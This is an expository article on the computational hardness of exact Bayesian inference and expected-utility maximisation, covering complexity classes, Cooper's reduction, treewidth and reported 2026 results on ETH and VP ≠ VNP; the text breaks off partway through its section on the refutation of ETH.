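# Computational limits on Bayesian inference and utility maximisation, and their consequences for the design of rational AI agents

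## The ideal rational agent and what its calculations cost

In decision theory, a rational agent holds its beliefs as probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule when it gets new evidence, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory problems require. In general, both Bayesian updating and maximising expected utility are intractable, which means that, as far as anyone knows, no algorithm can do either exactly and in reasonable time on every problem. In their most general form they are uncomputable, so no algorithm can do them however long it runs.

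In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian call the ideal perfect rationality and trace it from Aristotle's ethics through Arnauld's work on choice under uncertainty and Mill's utilitarianism to Frank Ramsey in 1931 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1947, who formalised it. A perfectly rational agent has exact Bayesian beliefs and chooses the best action the instant the evidence arrives. It need not be omniscient, because it averages over its own beliefs, which can be wrong. Russell and Subramanian conclude that no such agent exists outside trivial environments, since choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time. An essay published by Edge gives an example: a decision to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is not much use if it takes more than a few seconds. Russell and Subramanian would replace the ideal with bounded optimality, the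 property of running the program that does best in a given environment on a given machine.

### Two rules and one decision

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H in the light of evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior. The denominator, P(E), is the overall probability of the evidence, which the agent calculates by adding up P(E | H) × P(H) over every hypothesis it is considering. This sum is easy with two hypotheses, but much of the difficulty of Bayesian inference comes from calculating it.

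The expected utility of an action is the average value of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = sum over all states s of P(s | E) × U(a, s)

U(a, s) is the value of taking action a when the world is in state s. The agent calculates the expected utility (EU) of every available action and chooses the one with the highest EU.

Suppose one person in a hundred has a disease, and a test comes back positive for 90% of people who have it and 5% of those who don't. A doctor can either treat a patient or not. On a scale from 0 to 100, the outcome is worth 100 if the patient is healthy and untreated, 90 if healthy and treated, 80 if sick and treated, and 0 if sick and untreated.

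Without a test, treatment has an expected utility of 0.01 × 80 + 0.99 × 90 = 89.9, and leaving the patient alone has 0.99 × 100 = 99. The doctor should do nothing. Now the test comes back positive. Out of 10,000 people, 100 are sick and 90 of those test positive, while 495 of the 9,900 healthy people test positive too. The posterior is therefore 90/585, or about 15.4%. Treatment now comes to 0.154 × 80 + 0.846 × 90, about 88.5, against about 84.6 for doing nothing, so the doctor should treat, even though the patient is probably healthy. (With these utilities the balance tips once the probability of disease passes one in nine.)

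### The same sums with more variables

That example needed a table of four probabilities: sick or healthy, crossed with positive or negative. A real diagnosis involves dozens of symptoms, test results and possible diseases. The direct way to store beliefs about them is a joint table with one entry for each combination of values. For 30 yes-or-no variables, the table has 2³⁰ entries, or about a billion. If the doctor has observed five of the variables and wants the probability of one disease, she must add up the roughly 34 million entries that fit the observations, and then separately add up the half of them in which the disease is present. Each additional variable doubles the table. At 300 variables it has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, roughly twenty billion times the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. The number of possible actions grows in the same way. Thirty yes-or-no choices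 about treatment make about a billion combinations, each with its own expected utility.

A Bayesian network can define the same joint distribution without the full table. It is a graph with a small table of probabilities for each variable, and because most variables depend directly on only a few others, it needs only a few thousand numbers. This makes storage manageable, but it leaves open whether an algorithm can always compute the answer from the network without in effect working through the long sum. The large number of combinations doesn't prove this impossible, because clever algorithms can sometimes avoid examining them all.

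### Polynomial and exponential time

Recht (2026) describes one such algorithm in *Galactus the Devourer*. In 1965 Jack Edmonds was working on maximum matching, the problem of pairing up as many nodes of a graph as possible along its edges, using no node twice. One can list every matching and pick the largest, but the number of matchings grows exponentially with the size of the graph. Edmonds had a method that avoided the list, but he had no word for what was good about it. He tried "efficient" and then settled on "good" for want of anything better.

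The standard that computer scientists now use is polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the length n of its input, such as n² or n³, up to a constant factor. An exponential-time algorithm needs about 2ⁿ steps. For an input of length 100, n³ is a million steps, which a machine that does a billion steps a second finishes in a millisecond. The same machine would need about 40 trillion years for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and a machine a thousand times faster could handle only ten more units of input in the same time. Polynomial time is a crude standard, because an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps meets it but is useless in practice. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on the hardware.

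P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time on every input.

### 3-SAT and the classes around it

Most of the theory of hard problems hangs on one example, 3-SAT. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist who writes a blog with Bill Gasarch, defines it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) as the problem of determining whether a certain kind of logical formula has a satisfying assignment. The formula is an AND of clauses, and each clause is an OR of three variables or their negations. Here is a tiny one:

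(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)

A satisfying assignment is a choice of true or false for each variable that makes every clause true. The assignment that makes all three variables false fails, and so does the one that makes a and b true and c false. The other six of the eight possible assignments work, so the answer is yes. With 300 variables there are 2³⁰⁰ possible assignments, and no known algorithm solves every such formula in polynomial time.

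Checking a proposed assignment, however, takes one pass through the formula, so 3-SAT is in **NP**, the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have short certificates that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* points out that this definition is asymmetric, because it doesn't guarantee such certificates for no answers. Every problem in P is also in NP, since an algorithm that can solve a problem in polynomial time doesn't need the certificate.

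**#P** (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem, rather than only deciding whether one exists. For the little formula, the count is six. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since anyone who has the count can see whether it is zero, and it can be much harder. In the classic example, matching, Edmonds's algorithm finds a largest matching in polynomial time. But counting the perfect matchings between two equal groups of nodes, which are the matchings that include every node, amounts to computing the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones. The permanent is the determinant with the minus signs removed. Gaussian elimination computes the determinant quickly, but Leslie Valiant showed that the permanent is as hard as any problem in #P, a result that Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Fortnow also cites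 Toda's theorem, which shows that the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes built on top of NP, reduces to counting.

Counting matters for an agent with probabilistic beliefs because a probability can be a count of cases divided by the total number of cases. If a fair coin decides each of a, b and c, the formula is true with probability 6/8, because six of the eight equally likely assignments make it true.

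**PP** replaces the count with the yes-or-no question of whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. In the example, six of the eight do. The general problem allows any Boolean formula, because the majority question is easy for 3-SAT formulas. Questions such as whether a probability is above one half naturally belong to PP.

**PSPACE** contains every problem that an algorithm can solve in a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time. It includes NP, because a program can try all the assignments one after another, reusing the same memory, and it can count the satisfying assignments in the same way. A typical PSPACE problem is deciding who wins a game. Suppose one player chooses a, then an opponent chooses c, then the first player chooses b, and the first player wins if the formula comes out true. The first player can always win by making b the opposite of a. If the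 opponent instead chooses both b and c after seeing a, the opponent can win by making c false and b equal to a. Deciding who wins such games in general is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Planning in an uncertain world has a similar structure, because the agent's choices alternate with events it doesn't control.

### Reductions, hardness and completeness

Reductions give phrases like "as hard as" an exact meaning. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure f that turns each instance x of A into an instance f(x) of B, such that the answer to x is yes exactly when the answer to f(x) is yes. A fast algorithm for B then gives a fast algorithm for A, since we can compute f(x) and solve it instead of x.

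In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow's example of a hard problem is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, a group computer scientists call a clique. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but he writes that nobody knows a method for finding one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. 3-SAT can be turned into a clique problem. A formula with 300 clauses becomes a graph with 900 nodes, one for each of the three terms in each clause. An edge joins two nodes if they come from different clauses and don't contradict each other, as "a" and "not a" would. The graph contains a clique of 300 exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, because such a clique picks one term from every clause and all of those terms can be true together. Anyone who could always find large cliques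 quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved in the early 1970s that satisfiability is NP-complete, and it follows that 3-SAT is too. Since then, proving a new problem NP-hard has required only one reduction, from 3-SAT or another NP-hard problem to the new one. A reduction from the new problem to 3-SAT shows only that the new problem is no harder than 3-SAT. Fortnow puts the number of problems known to be NP-complete in the tens of thousands. If any one of them has a fast algorithm, they all do. Hardness and completeness for #P, PP and PSPACE work the same way, with a slightly looser notion of reduction for counting.

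### Hard, impossible, and hard only sometimes

Intractable problems are still solvable in principle. A program that tries all 2³⁰⁰ assignments will stop with the right answer if it has enough time. But no program can solve every instance of an uncomputable problem, however long it runs. The standard example, which goes back to Alan Turing in 1936, is the halting problem of determining, for any given program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose a checker always got this right. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the checker's answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the checker cannot exist. This result doesn't depend on the speed of the hardware or on any conjecture about P and NP.

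Intractability also describes the worst case. A problem is intractable if no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, so one rare family of hard instances is enough to make a problem intractable, even though many other instances may be easy. Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024) note in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms* that programs often solve satisfiability problems very efficiently in practice, but still take exponential time on some practical instances.

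The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of places, is also NP-hard, yet very large instances have been solved. Eurasia Review reports that on 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. By June researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his was at most a hundredth of one percent too long. It took until May 2004 to close the remaining gap of 69 units and prove that his tour was the shortest. The whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on a single machine. This is consistent with the hardness theorem, which concerns all maps at once, so we can infer little from it about any particular map. The example also shows how much of the computation can go into proving that an answer is the best one.

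### What rests on P ≠ NP

Reductions are theorems, so they hold whether or not P = NP. The same is true of the uncomputability of the halting problem. Mathematicians have also proved that some computable problems, such as deciding who wins from a given chess position on boards of any size, require exponential time. But concluding that an NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm requires assuming that P ≠ NP. A weaker assumption is enough for the hardest problems in #P, PP and PSPACE. If P ≠ NP, they have no polynomial-time algorithms either, but as far as anyone knows, they could lack such algorithms even if P = NP.

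Whether P = NP was still an open question in early December 2026. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a list, drafted about two years earlier, of reasons to believe P ≠ NP. One is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm for satisfiability and failed. Another, which the post treats as more compelling, is that such an algorithm would give fast algorithms for every other problem in NP. The argument from failure now looks weaker because the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the 1999 conjecture that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables, had much the same support until OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. The new algorithms are still far from polynomial, and 3-SAT remains intractable if P ≠ NP.

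In November the two companies proved a result that points the other way, Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. It implies that no polynomial-size circuit built from additions and multiplications computes the permanent. The conjecture is the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computation, and that the proof offers no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

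Specialists disagree about how close a resolution of P versus NP is, but much less about which way it will go. The theorist Scott Aaronson had put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 97%. He lowered it to 95% after the October refutation, then raised it to 96% on the news of VP ≠ VNP (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). A day later, after OpenAI released further lower bounds, he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far" (Aaronson 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*). Tel Aviv University's Or Zamir was more guarded and thought the chance of a resolution might have gone from 1% to 5% (Infobae 2026, *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática*). Fortnow, writing in Computational Complexity on 3 December, expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", because a proof would have to rule out every possible efficient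 algorithm and nobody understands computation well enough to do that. He also notes that the formal answer might not match what is feasible in practice. P might equal NP by way of an algorithm too slow for anyone to run, or P ≠ NP might be true while existing solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about.

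## Why exact Bayesian inference is hard in general

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles that has one variable at each node. If an arrow runs from one variable to another, the first is a parent of the second. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values, and the probability of a complete set of values is the product of one entry from each table:

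P(x1, ..., xn) = P(x1 | parents of x1) × ... × P(xn | parents of xn)

In the doctor's example, the disease is the only parent of the test result. Suppose she runs the test twice, and the results are independent once we know whether the patient is sick. The network then has three nodes and two arrows. The probability that a patient is sick and tests positive twice is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081. The probability that a patient is healthy and tests positive twice is 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002475. After two positive results, the posterior probability that the patient is sick is 0.0081/(0.0081 + 0.002475), or about 77%.

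*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) defines inference as computing P(Y | Z = z), where Z contains the variables the agent has observed and Y the ones it wants to know about. All other variables are hidden, and the direct method sums a product over every combination of their values. Huggins measures problem size by the total size of the network's tables, and the hardness results depend on this choice. An agent that had the full joint table could answer any query in time proportional to the table's size, but that table would be exponentially larger than the network.

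### Cooper's reduction from 3-SAT

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. His proof works, as Huggins explains, because a Bayesian network can encode a satisfiability problem. A standard version of the construction turns any 3-SAT formula into a network in three steps:

1. Each variable in the formula becomes a node with no parents that is true with probability 1/2, like a fair coin.
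2. Each clause becomes a node whose parents are the three variables it mentions. Its table has eight rows and contains only zeros and ones. The node is certain to be true if the clause holds and certain to be false if it doesn't.
3. A final node is true exactly when every clause node is true.

The third step uses a chain of small nodes, because a single node with 1,200 parents would need a table with 2¹²⁰⁰ rows. The first node in the chain is the AND of clauses one and two, the next is the AND of that result and clause three, and so on. A formula with 300 variables and 1,200 clauses becomes a network with 2,699 nodes, whose tables contain fewer than 15,000 numbers in total. A program can write out the network in a fraction of a second.

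Take this formula:

(x1 or x2 or not x3) and (not x1 or x2 or x3)

Three coins have eight equally likely outcomes. The first clause fails only when x1 and x2 are false and x3 is true. The second fails only when x1 is true and x2 and x3 are false. The other six outcomes satisfy both clauses, so the final node is true with probability 6/8, or 0.75.

Each clause is true with probability 7/8, but the clauses share variables and are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives the wrong answer, 49/64 (about 0.766). This is easy to correct by hand because the two clauses never fail together. With hundreds of overlapping clauses, the corrections involve every combination of clauses that can fail together, and there can be exponentially many of those.

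If k of the 2ⁿ assignments satisfy the formula, the final node is true with probability k/2ⁿ, which is zero exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. So anyone with a polynomial-time algorithm for exact inference could solve 3-SAT in polynomial time by building the network, computing one probability and checking whether it is zero.

This query involves no evidence, so one might wonder whether Bayesian updating itself could still be easy. It isn't, and one more coin is enough to prove it. Call the coin b, and add a node E that is true if b is true or the final node is true. If the final node has probability p, Bayes' rule gives

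P(b | E) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5p) = 1 / (1 + p)

For the formula above, the posterior is 1/1.75, about 0.57. The posterior is exactly 1 when a formula is unsatisfiable and less than 1 otherwise, so updating a belief about one coin on one observation is also NP-hard.

Like other hardness theorems, Cooper's is about the worst case. The networks constructed from hard formulas are densely connected, but exact inference takes little computation in networks that are close to being trees, as measured by treewidth.

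### Inference as counting

The final node's probability can be used to count the assignments that satisfy the formula, whereas 3-SAT only requires determining whether one exists. Multiplying the probability, 0.75, by the number of possible assignments, eight, gives six satisfying assignments. The same calculation works for any formula, so exact inference is at least as hard as counting solutions, which makes it #P-hard.

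Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that counting remains intractable for very simple formulas, including ones for which satisfiability is easy. One kind is the monotone formula, which contains no negations. An example is

(a or b) and (b or c)

Setting every variable to true always satisfies a monotone formula, so there is nothing to decide. In this one, five of the eight assignments work, but no known algorithm can count them in polynomial time for monotone formulas in general. Roth's result also covers Horn formulas, which consist of rules such as "if fever and rash, then measles", and it holds even when the clauses are short and each variable appears only a few times. As Roth points out, deciding whether a Horn formula is satisfiable takes only linear time. An agent whose knowledge consists of such rules can thus draw logical conclusions quickly, while working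 out how probable a conclusion is may be intractable. (For most of these formulas Roth found that even approximating the count is intractable.)

Exact inference is also no harder than counting. Suppose every table entry is a binary fraction such as 5/8. Three fair coins have eight outcomes, so a node that is true on exactly five of them is true with probability 5/8. If we replace every table this way, all the randomness comes from fair coins, and the probability of an event is the number of coin outcomes in which it occurs divided by the total number of outcomes. A posterior is then the ratio of two counts.

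A natural objection is that Cooper's networks are artificial. Their clause nodes follow strict logical rules, whereas a real symptom seldom follows from a disease with certainty. Huggins concludes from the research that determinism is "the enemy", but that conclusion comes from results about approximation. For exact answers noise doesn't help, as a short derivation shows. Let each clause node take the wrong value with probability e, drop the final node, and ask for the probability that all m clause nodes are true. An assignment that violates k clauses now contributes

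eᵏ × (1 − e)ᵐ⁻ᵏ / 2ⁿ

In the formula with two clauses, six assignments violate no clause and two violate one. With e = 0.1, the answer is (6 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.09)/8 = 0.63. Repeating the calculation at m + 1 different noise levels gives m + 1 linear equations, and solving them gives the number of assignments that violate no clause. An algorithm that was fast and exact on networks whose error rates all lie between 10% and 20% could therefore count the solutions of any 3-SAT formula.

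### Thresholds and most probable explanations

An agent often doesn't need the exact probability. The doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above one in nine, so she only needs to know whether it exceeds that threshold. Kwisthout (2007) lists this yes-or-no version of inference as PP-complete. It is linked to PP because a network can encode any Boolean formula with one node for each AND, OR and NOT, and its last node has a probability above one half exactly when most assignments satisfy the formula.

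In the worst case, the threshold question is hardly easier than the original one, because the answers to relatively few threshold questions determine the exact value. In Cooper's example, the final node's probability must be a multiple of 1/8. If it is above 1/2, not above 3/4, and above 5/8, it must be 6/8. With 300 coins, this method takes about 300 questions, so if each could be answered quickly, exact inference would be fast too.

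Another common query is for the most probable explanation, the most likely set of values for all the unobserved variables. Finding it requires no sum over hidden variables. Computing the probability of a proposed explanation takes one multiplication per table, so deciding whether any explanation has probability at least q is in NP. But there are exponentially many explanations to search. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994) proves that finding the best one is NP-hard, and that it stays NP-hard under various restrictions on the shape of the graph. The same technique shows that Cooper's theorem holds even for a narrower class of networks.

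MAP (maximum a posteriori) now usually refers to a slightly different query, though the 1994 title uses it for complete explanations. In this query, the agent seeks the most likely values of only some variables and must sum over the rest. The two queries can give different answers. Suppose that, after the evidence, one strain of influenza has a probability of 40% and three strains of the common cold have 20% each. The most probable explanation is influenza with that strain. If the doctor cares only about the disease, the answer is a cold, at 60%.

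This version of MAP is harder because checking even one of the exponentially many candidates requires summing over the hidden variables, which is a counting problem. According to Kwisthout, it is NP^PP-complete. NP^PP is the class of problems whose yes answers have short certificates that an algorithm can check in polynomial time with the help of a solver for PP problems.

Checking that a model fits common sense can be as hard. For example, a designer might want to check that a network is monotone, meaning roughly that worse symptoms never make a serious disease less likely. According to Kwisthout, this problem is complete for co-NP^PP, the counterpart of NP^PP in which "no" answers have certificates. The certificate here is a pair of observations in which the worse symptoms make the disease less likely, and checking it takes two rounds of inference.

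### Checking that probabilities are coherent

So far we have assumed that the agent has a network, and any valid probability tables for a network define a joint distribution. An agent might instead have a list of judgements, each with a probability. The judgements are coherent if at least one joint distribution fits them all. The problem of deciding whether such a distribution exists is called probabilistic satisfiability.

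Suppose three countries are each deciding whether to sign a treaty, and a forecaster thinks that any two of them have a 70% chance of making different choices. Any two of these probabilities can be right together, but all three cannot. There are only two choices, so at most two of the three pairs can differ in any outcome, and the three probabilities can add up to no more than 2. The forecaster's add up to 2.1. Someone could sell her three tickets at 70 cents each, one for each pair, that pay a dollar if the pair differs. She would pay $2.10 and get back at most $2.

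The contradiction is easy to find with three countries, but checking whether a long list of probability judgements is coherent is NP-hard. We can show this by reduction from 3-SAT, assigning probability 1 to every clause of a formula. A distribution fits these judgements only if every assignment with positive probability satisfies every clause, so the judgements are coherent exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

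The problem is in NP, though this is less obvious because a joint distribution over n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ probabilities, too many to list in a certificate. The m judgements impose only m linear equations, plus one more because the probabilities must add up to 1. By a standard result in linear programming, if these equations have a non-negative solution, they have one in which at most m + 1 of the probabilities are above zero. The certificate lists those few assignments and their probabilities, and checking it takes simple arithmetic. Probabilistic satisfiability is therefore NP-complete, as Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988.

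An agent can avoid this check by storing its beliefs as a Bayesian network, which is coherent by construction. But computing probabilities from the network is #P-hard.

### Arithmetic circuits and the proof that VP ≠ VNP

The reductions show that exact inference has no polynomial-time algorithm if P ≠ NP. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI proved a theorem that has a consequence for inference without assuming P ≠ NP, although it applies only to one way of computing.

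An arithmetic circuit combines input numbers and constants by addition and multiplication, and can reuse intermediate results any number of times. Some inference software compiles a Bayesian network into such a circuit, an approach that Adnan Darwiche developed in the early 2000s. Compiling can be slow, but the program does it only once. Afterwards it can compute a probability from new evidence or new probability-table entries in one pass through the circuit. The time each pass takes depends on the size of the circuit, so passes are fast for every network only if every network has a small circuit.

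Leslie Valiant's classes VP and VNP make this kind of question precise. VP contains the families of polynomials, with polynomially many variables and polynomially bounded degree, that polynomial-size arithmetic circuits compute. Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way*, define VNP as the families of the form

P(x) = sum over all y in {0,1}ᵐ of Q(x, y)

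where Q is in VP and m is polynomially bounded. They compare Q to an efficient verifier and the sum to a #P function, which counts the solutions a verifier accepts. Bayesian inference has the same form. The product of table entries is easy to compute for any one assignment, and the sum runs over exponentially many assignments to the hidden variables. *The Algebraic Cost of a Boolean Sum* (2025) looks at what such a sum costs, and finds that the permanent and the determinant differ in exactly this respect.

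Valiant conjectured in 1979 that VP ≠ VNP, and he had shown that it is enough to prove that the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof, and OpenAI released another later the same day. According to Computational Complexity, Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an n × n matrix needs circuits of size at least 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3), which eventually exceeds every polynomial. Aaronson reports that OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, and he thinks the methods look similar. Both proofs end with a diagonalisation, the type of argument Turing used for the halting problem, and the proof assistant Lean has checked both.

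According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the finding is mostly of interest to complexity theorists for now. None of the accounts of the proofs mentions Bayesian networks, but the consequence for inference can be derived from a seating problem. Suppose n guests enter a room with n chairs. Each guest independently picks a chair or stays standing, and guest i picks chair j with probability a_ij. The problem is to find the probability that every guest gets a chair without sharing. The Bayesian network for this problem has a node for each guest's choice, a node for each pair of guests that is true if both picked chairs and the chairs differ, and a chain of AND nodes. The size of each node's probability table is polynomial in n.

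Suppose there are two guests and two chairs. The first guest picks chairs 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the second with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. They avoid sharing a chair if each takes the chair with their own number or if they swap, so the probability that they don't share is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. This sum is the permanent of the matrix of probabilities. (The determinant subtracts the second product, which gives 0.30.) The same holds for any number of guests, because each seating without sharing contributes one product to the permanent. The permanent of a 13 × 13 matrix already has more than six billion products, as NDTV points out.

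Suppose someone compiles the seating network into an arithmetic circuit that takes the probabilities a_ij as inputs and always gives the correct answer. Because guests may also stand, these probabilities can vary independently within a small range. Two polynomials that agree throughout such a range are identical, so the circuit computes the permanent, and by the November theorem its size grows faster than any polynomial. Some families of Bayesian networks therefore have no polynomial-size arithmetic circuits for exact inference, even if P = NP.

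The new theorem has modest practical consequences. The circuits that inference software normally produces contain no subtraction, and Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved in 1982 that such circuits need exponential size to compute the permanent. Their result left open whether circuits with subtraction could be much smaller, because subtraction lets terms cancel. Cancellation makes the determinant easy to compute, although it has as many terms as the permanent. The new theorem shows that cancellation cannot reduce the circuits to polynomial size. It also rules out rewriting the seating problem as the determinant of a matrix of polynomial size, which would have been another way to compute the answer quickly.

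The new bound is also far below the size of the best known circuits, about 2ⁿ. If the unknown constant in Anthropic's exponent were 1 and the logarithm were base 2, a matrix with 1,024 rows would need at least three million operations, while the best known method uses roughly 2¹⁰²⁴.

The theorem concerns circuits that work for every choice of table entries. If the entries are fixed and there is only one query, a trivial circuit can output the answer, which is a single number. The theorem also does not cover ordinary programs, which can read the digits of a number and branch on them. *Computational Complexity* gives an example of how much the Boolean and algebraic settings can differ. Deciding whether a simple two-layer Boolean circuit ever outputs true is NP-complete. In the algebraic counterpart, the problem is to decide whether an arithmetic circuit in VP computes anything other than zero,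 and a fast randomised algorithm does this by putting in random numbers and checking whether the result is zero.

According to Chukhin and colleagues, if PP, the class of the threshold queries, has no polynomial-size Boolean circuits, then a version of VP ≠ VNP holds for arithmetic circuits. Proving the conclusion doesn't prove the premise, so threshold inference might still have small Boolean circuits. The theorem also leaves P versus NP open, so a polynomial-time program for exact inference on every network could still exist, though only if P = NP.

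## Structure that makes exact inference cheap, and whether anything else does

Cooper's theorem is about Bayesian networks as a general class, and exact inference is easy in many of them. Suppose each of 100 days is either wet or dry, and each day's weather depends directly only on the day before, so the network is a chain of 100 variables. Day 1 is wet with probability 0.2. Each later day is wet with probability 0.7 if the day before was wet, and 0.2 if it was dry. A forecaster wants the probability that day 100 is wet.

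The joint table has 2¹⁰⁰ entries. A machine that does a billion operations a second would take about 20 trillion years to add up the half in which day 100 is wet. But the forecaster can go one day at a time. Day 2 is wet with probability 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30. Day 3 depends only on day 2, so she can now forget day 1 and calculate that day 3 is wet with probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35. After 99 such steps, which take about 600 additions and multiplications in total, she has the exact answer, which is 0.4 to 30 decimal places.

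This method is called variable elimination, and it works because multiplication distributes over addition:

sum over x1, x2 of P(x1) P(x2 | x1) P(x3 | x2) = sum over x2 of P(x3 | x2) × [sum over x1 of P(x1) P(x2 | x1)]

The bracket is a table with two entries, one for each value of x2. In a general network, the algorithm picks a variable, multiplies together all the tables that include it, sums over its values, and replaces those tables with the result. If the forecaster knows that day 50 was wet, the algorithm first deletes every entry that contradicts this.

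### Treewidth

The time and memory that variable elimination needs depend on how large the new tables get. Their sizes can be tracked with a graph that has a node for each variable and an edge between any two variables that appear in the same table. For a Bayesian network, this is the original graph with the arrow directions ignored and all the parents of each node joined to one another. When the algorithm eliminates a variable, the new table includes all of that variable's neighbours, so they all become joined. If there are w neighbours with two values each, the new table has 2ʷ entries.

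The order in which variables are eliminated affects how large the tables get. For example, if a disease has 99 possible symptoms, each depending only on the disease, eliminating the disease first creates a table over all 99 symptoms, with 2⁹⁹ entries, whereas eliminating the symptoms first never creates a table with more than two entries.

The width of an elimination order is the largest number of neighbours any variable has when it is eliminated. The treewidth of the graph is the smallest width over all orders. Chains and trees have treewidth 1, a ring has treewidth 2, and n variables all joined to one another have treewidth n − 1. With the best order, elimination takes time roughly proportional to n × 2ʷ, where w is the treewidth, so the time grows linearly with the size of the network if w stays fixed.

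Exact inference is harder on a grid than on a chain. A black-and-white image of 30 by 30 pixels can be modelled with a table for each pair of adjacent pixels that makes some combinations more likely than others. This is an undirected graphical model, which works like a Bayesian network except that its tables need not contain probabilities, so the algorithm must divide by the total at the end. If the algorithm eliminates the pixels row by row, the 30 remaining pixels along the boundary become joined to one another, so the tables grow to 2³⁰ entries, about a billion. No other order avoids this, because an n-by-n grid has treewidth n. Eliminating all 900 pixels takes a few trillion steps, which is feasible, but a 60-by-60 grid needs tables with about a billion billion entries.

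Exact inference can take a lot of computation even when each variable has few direct dependencies, as in the grid, where no pixel has more than four neighbours. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) shows that randomly generated networks also lose bounded treewidth while they are still sparse. Finding the best elimination order is itself NP-hard, so inference software relies on rules of thumb to choose one.

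### The theorem of 2010

Variable elimination is only one algorithm, and its cost on a grid doesn't prove that every other algorithm would be slow too. In 2010 Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, argued that no algorithm could escape the dependence on treewidth. They considered the question of whether a posterior is above zero, and proved that if an algorithm answers it for arbitrary networks in time

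f(G) × ‖B‖^o(w / log w)

then the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. G is the graph with the parents joined, w is its treewidth, ‖B‖ is the size of the network in bits, and f can be any computable function. The o(...) stands for anything that grows more slowly than the expression inside it. If ETH holds, the exponent of the network's size must therefore grow almost as fast as the treewidth.

The proof uses ETH through constraint satisfaction, the problem of giving each variable a value so that every constrained pair takes an allowed combination. In 2007, Dániel Marx proved that, under ETH, no algorithm solves this problem within a similar time bound. Kwisthout and his co-authors turned each constraint problem into a Bayesian network, with a node for each variable, a node for each constraint, and AND nodes to check that all the constraints hold. The difficulty was keeping the treewidth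 from growing. A single AND node with all the constraints as parents would connect them all, and even a balanced tree of small AND nodes can greatly raise the treewidth. They instead arranged the AND nodes to follow the structure of the original graph, which adds at most three to the treewidth. A fast inference algorithm would therefore solve constraint problems fast enough to contradict Marx's theorem.

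If P ≠ NP, Cooper's theorem already rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for all networks, so ETH adds only a rate of growth. The ETH result covers only algorithms that accept every network, and Kwisthout and colleagues left open whether special structures, such as planar graphs, might allow faster ones. It also depends on variables with many possible values. Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha make this objection to Marx's theorem in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012, first presented in 2008), since most inference problems involve variables with only a few values.

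### How two AI models refuted ETH

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It is the conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in time 2^(cn). Researchers have found algorithms that run in about 1.31ⁿ time, much faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. ETH is consistent with these algorithms, but it implies that the base cannot get arbitrarily close to 1.

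On Monday 26 October 2026, as the news agency AFP reported in The Standard, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the hypothesis. Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

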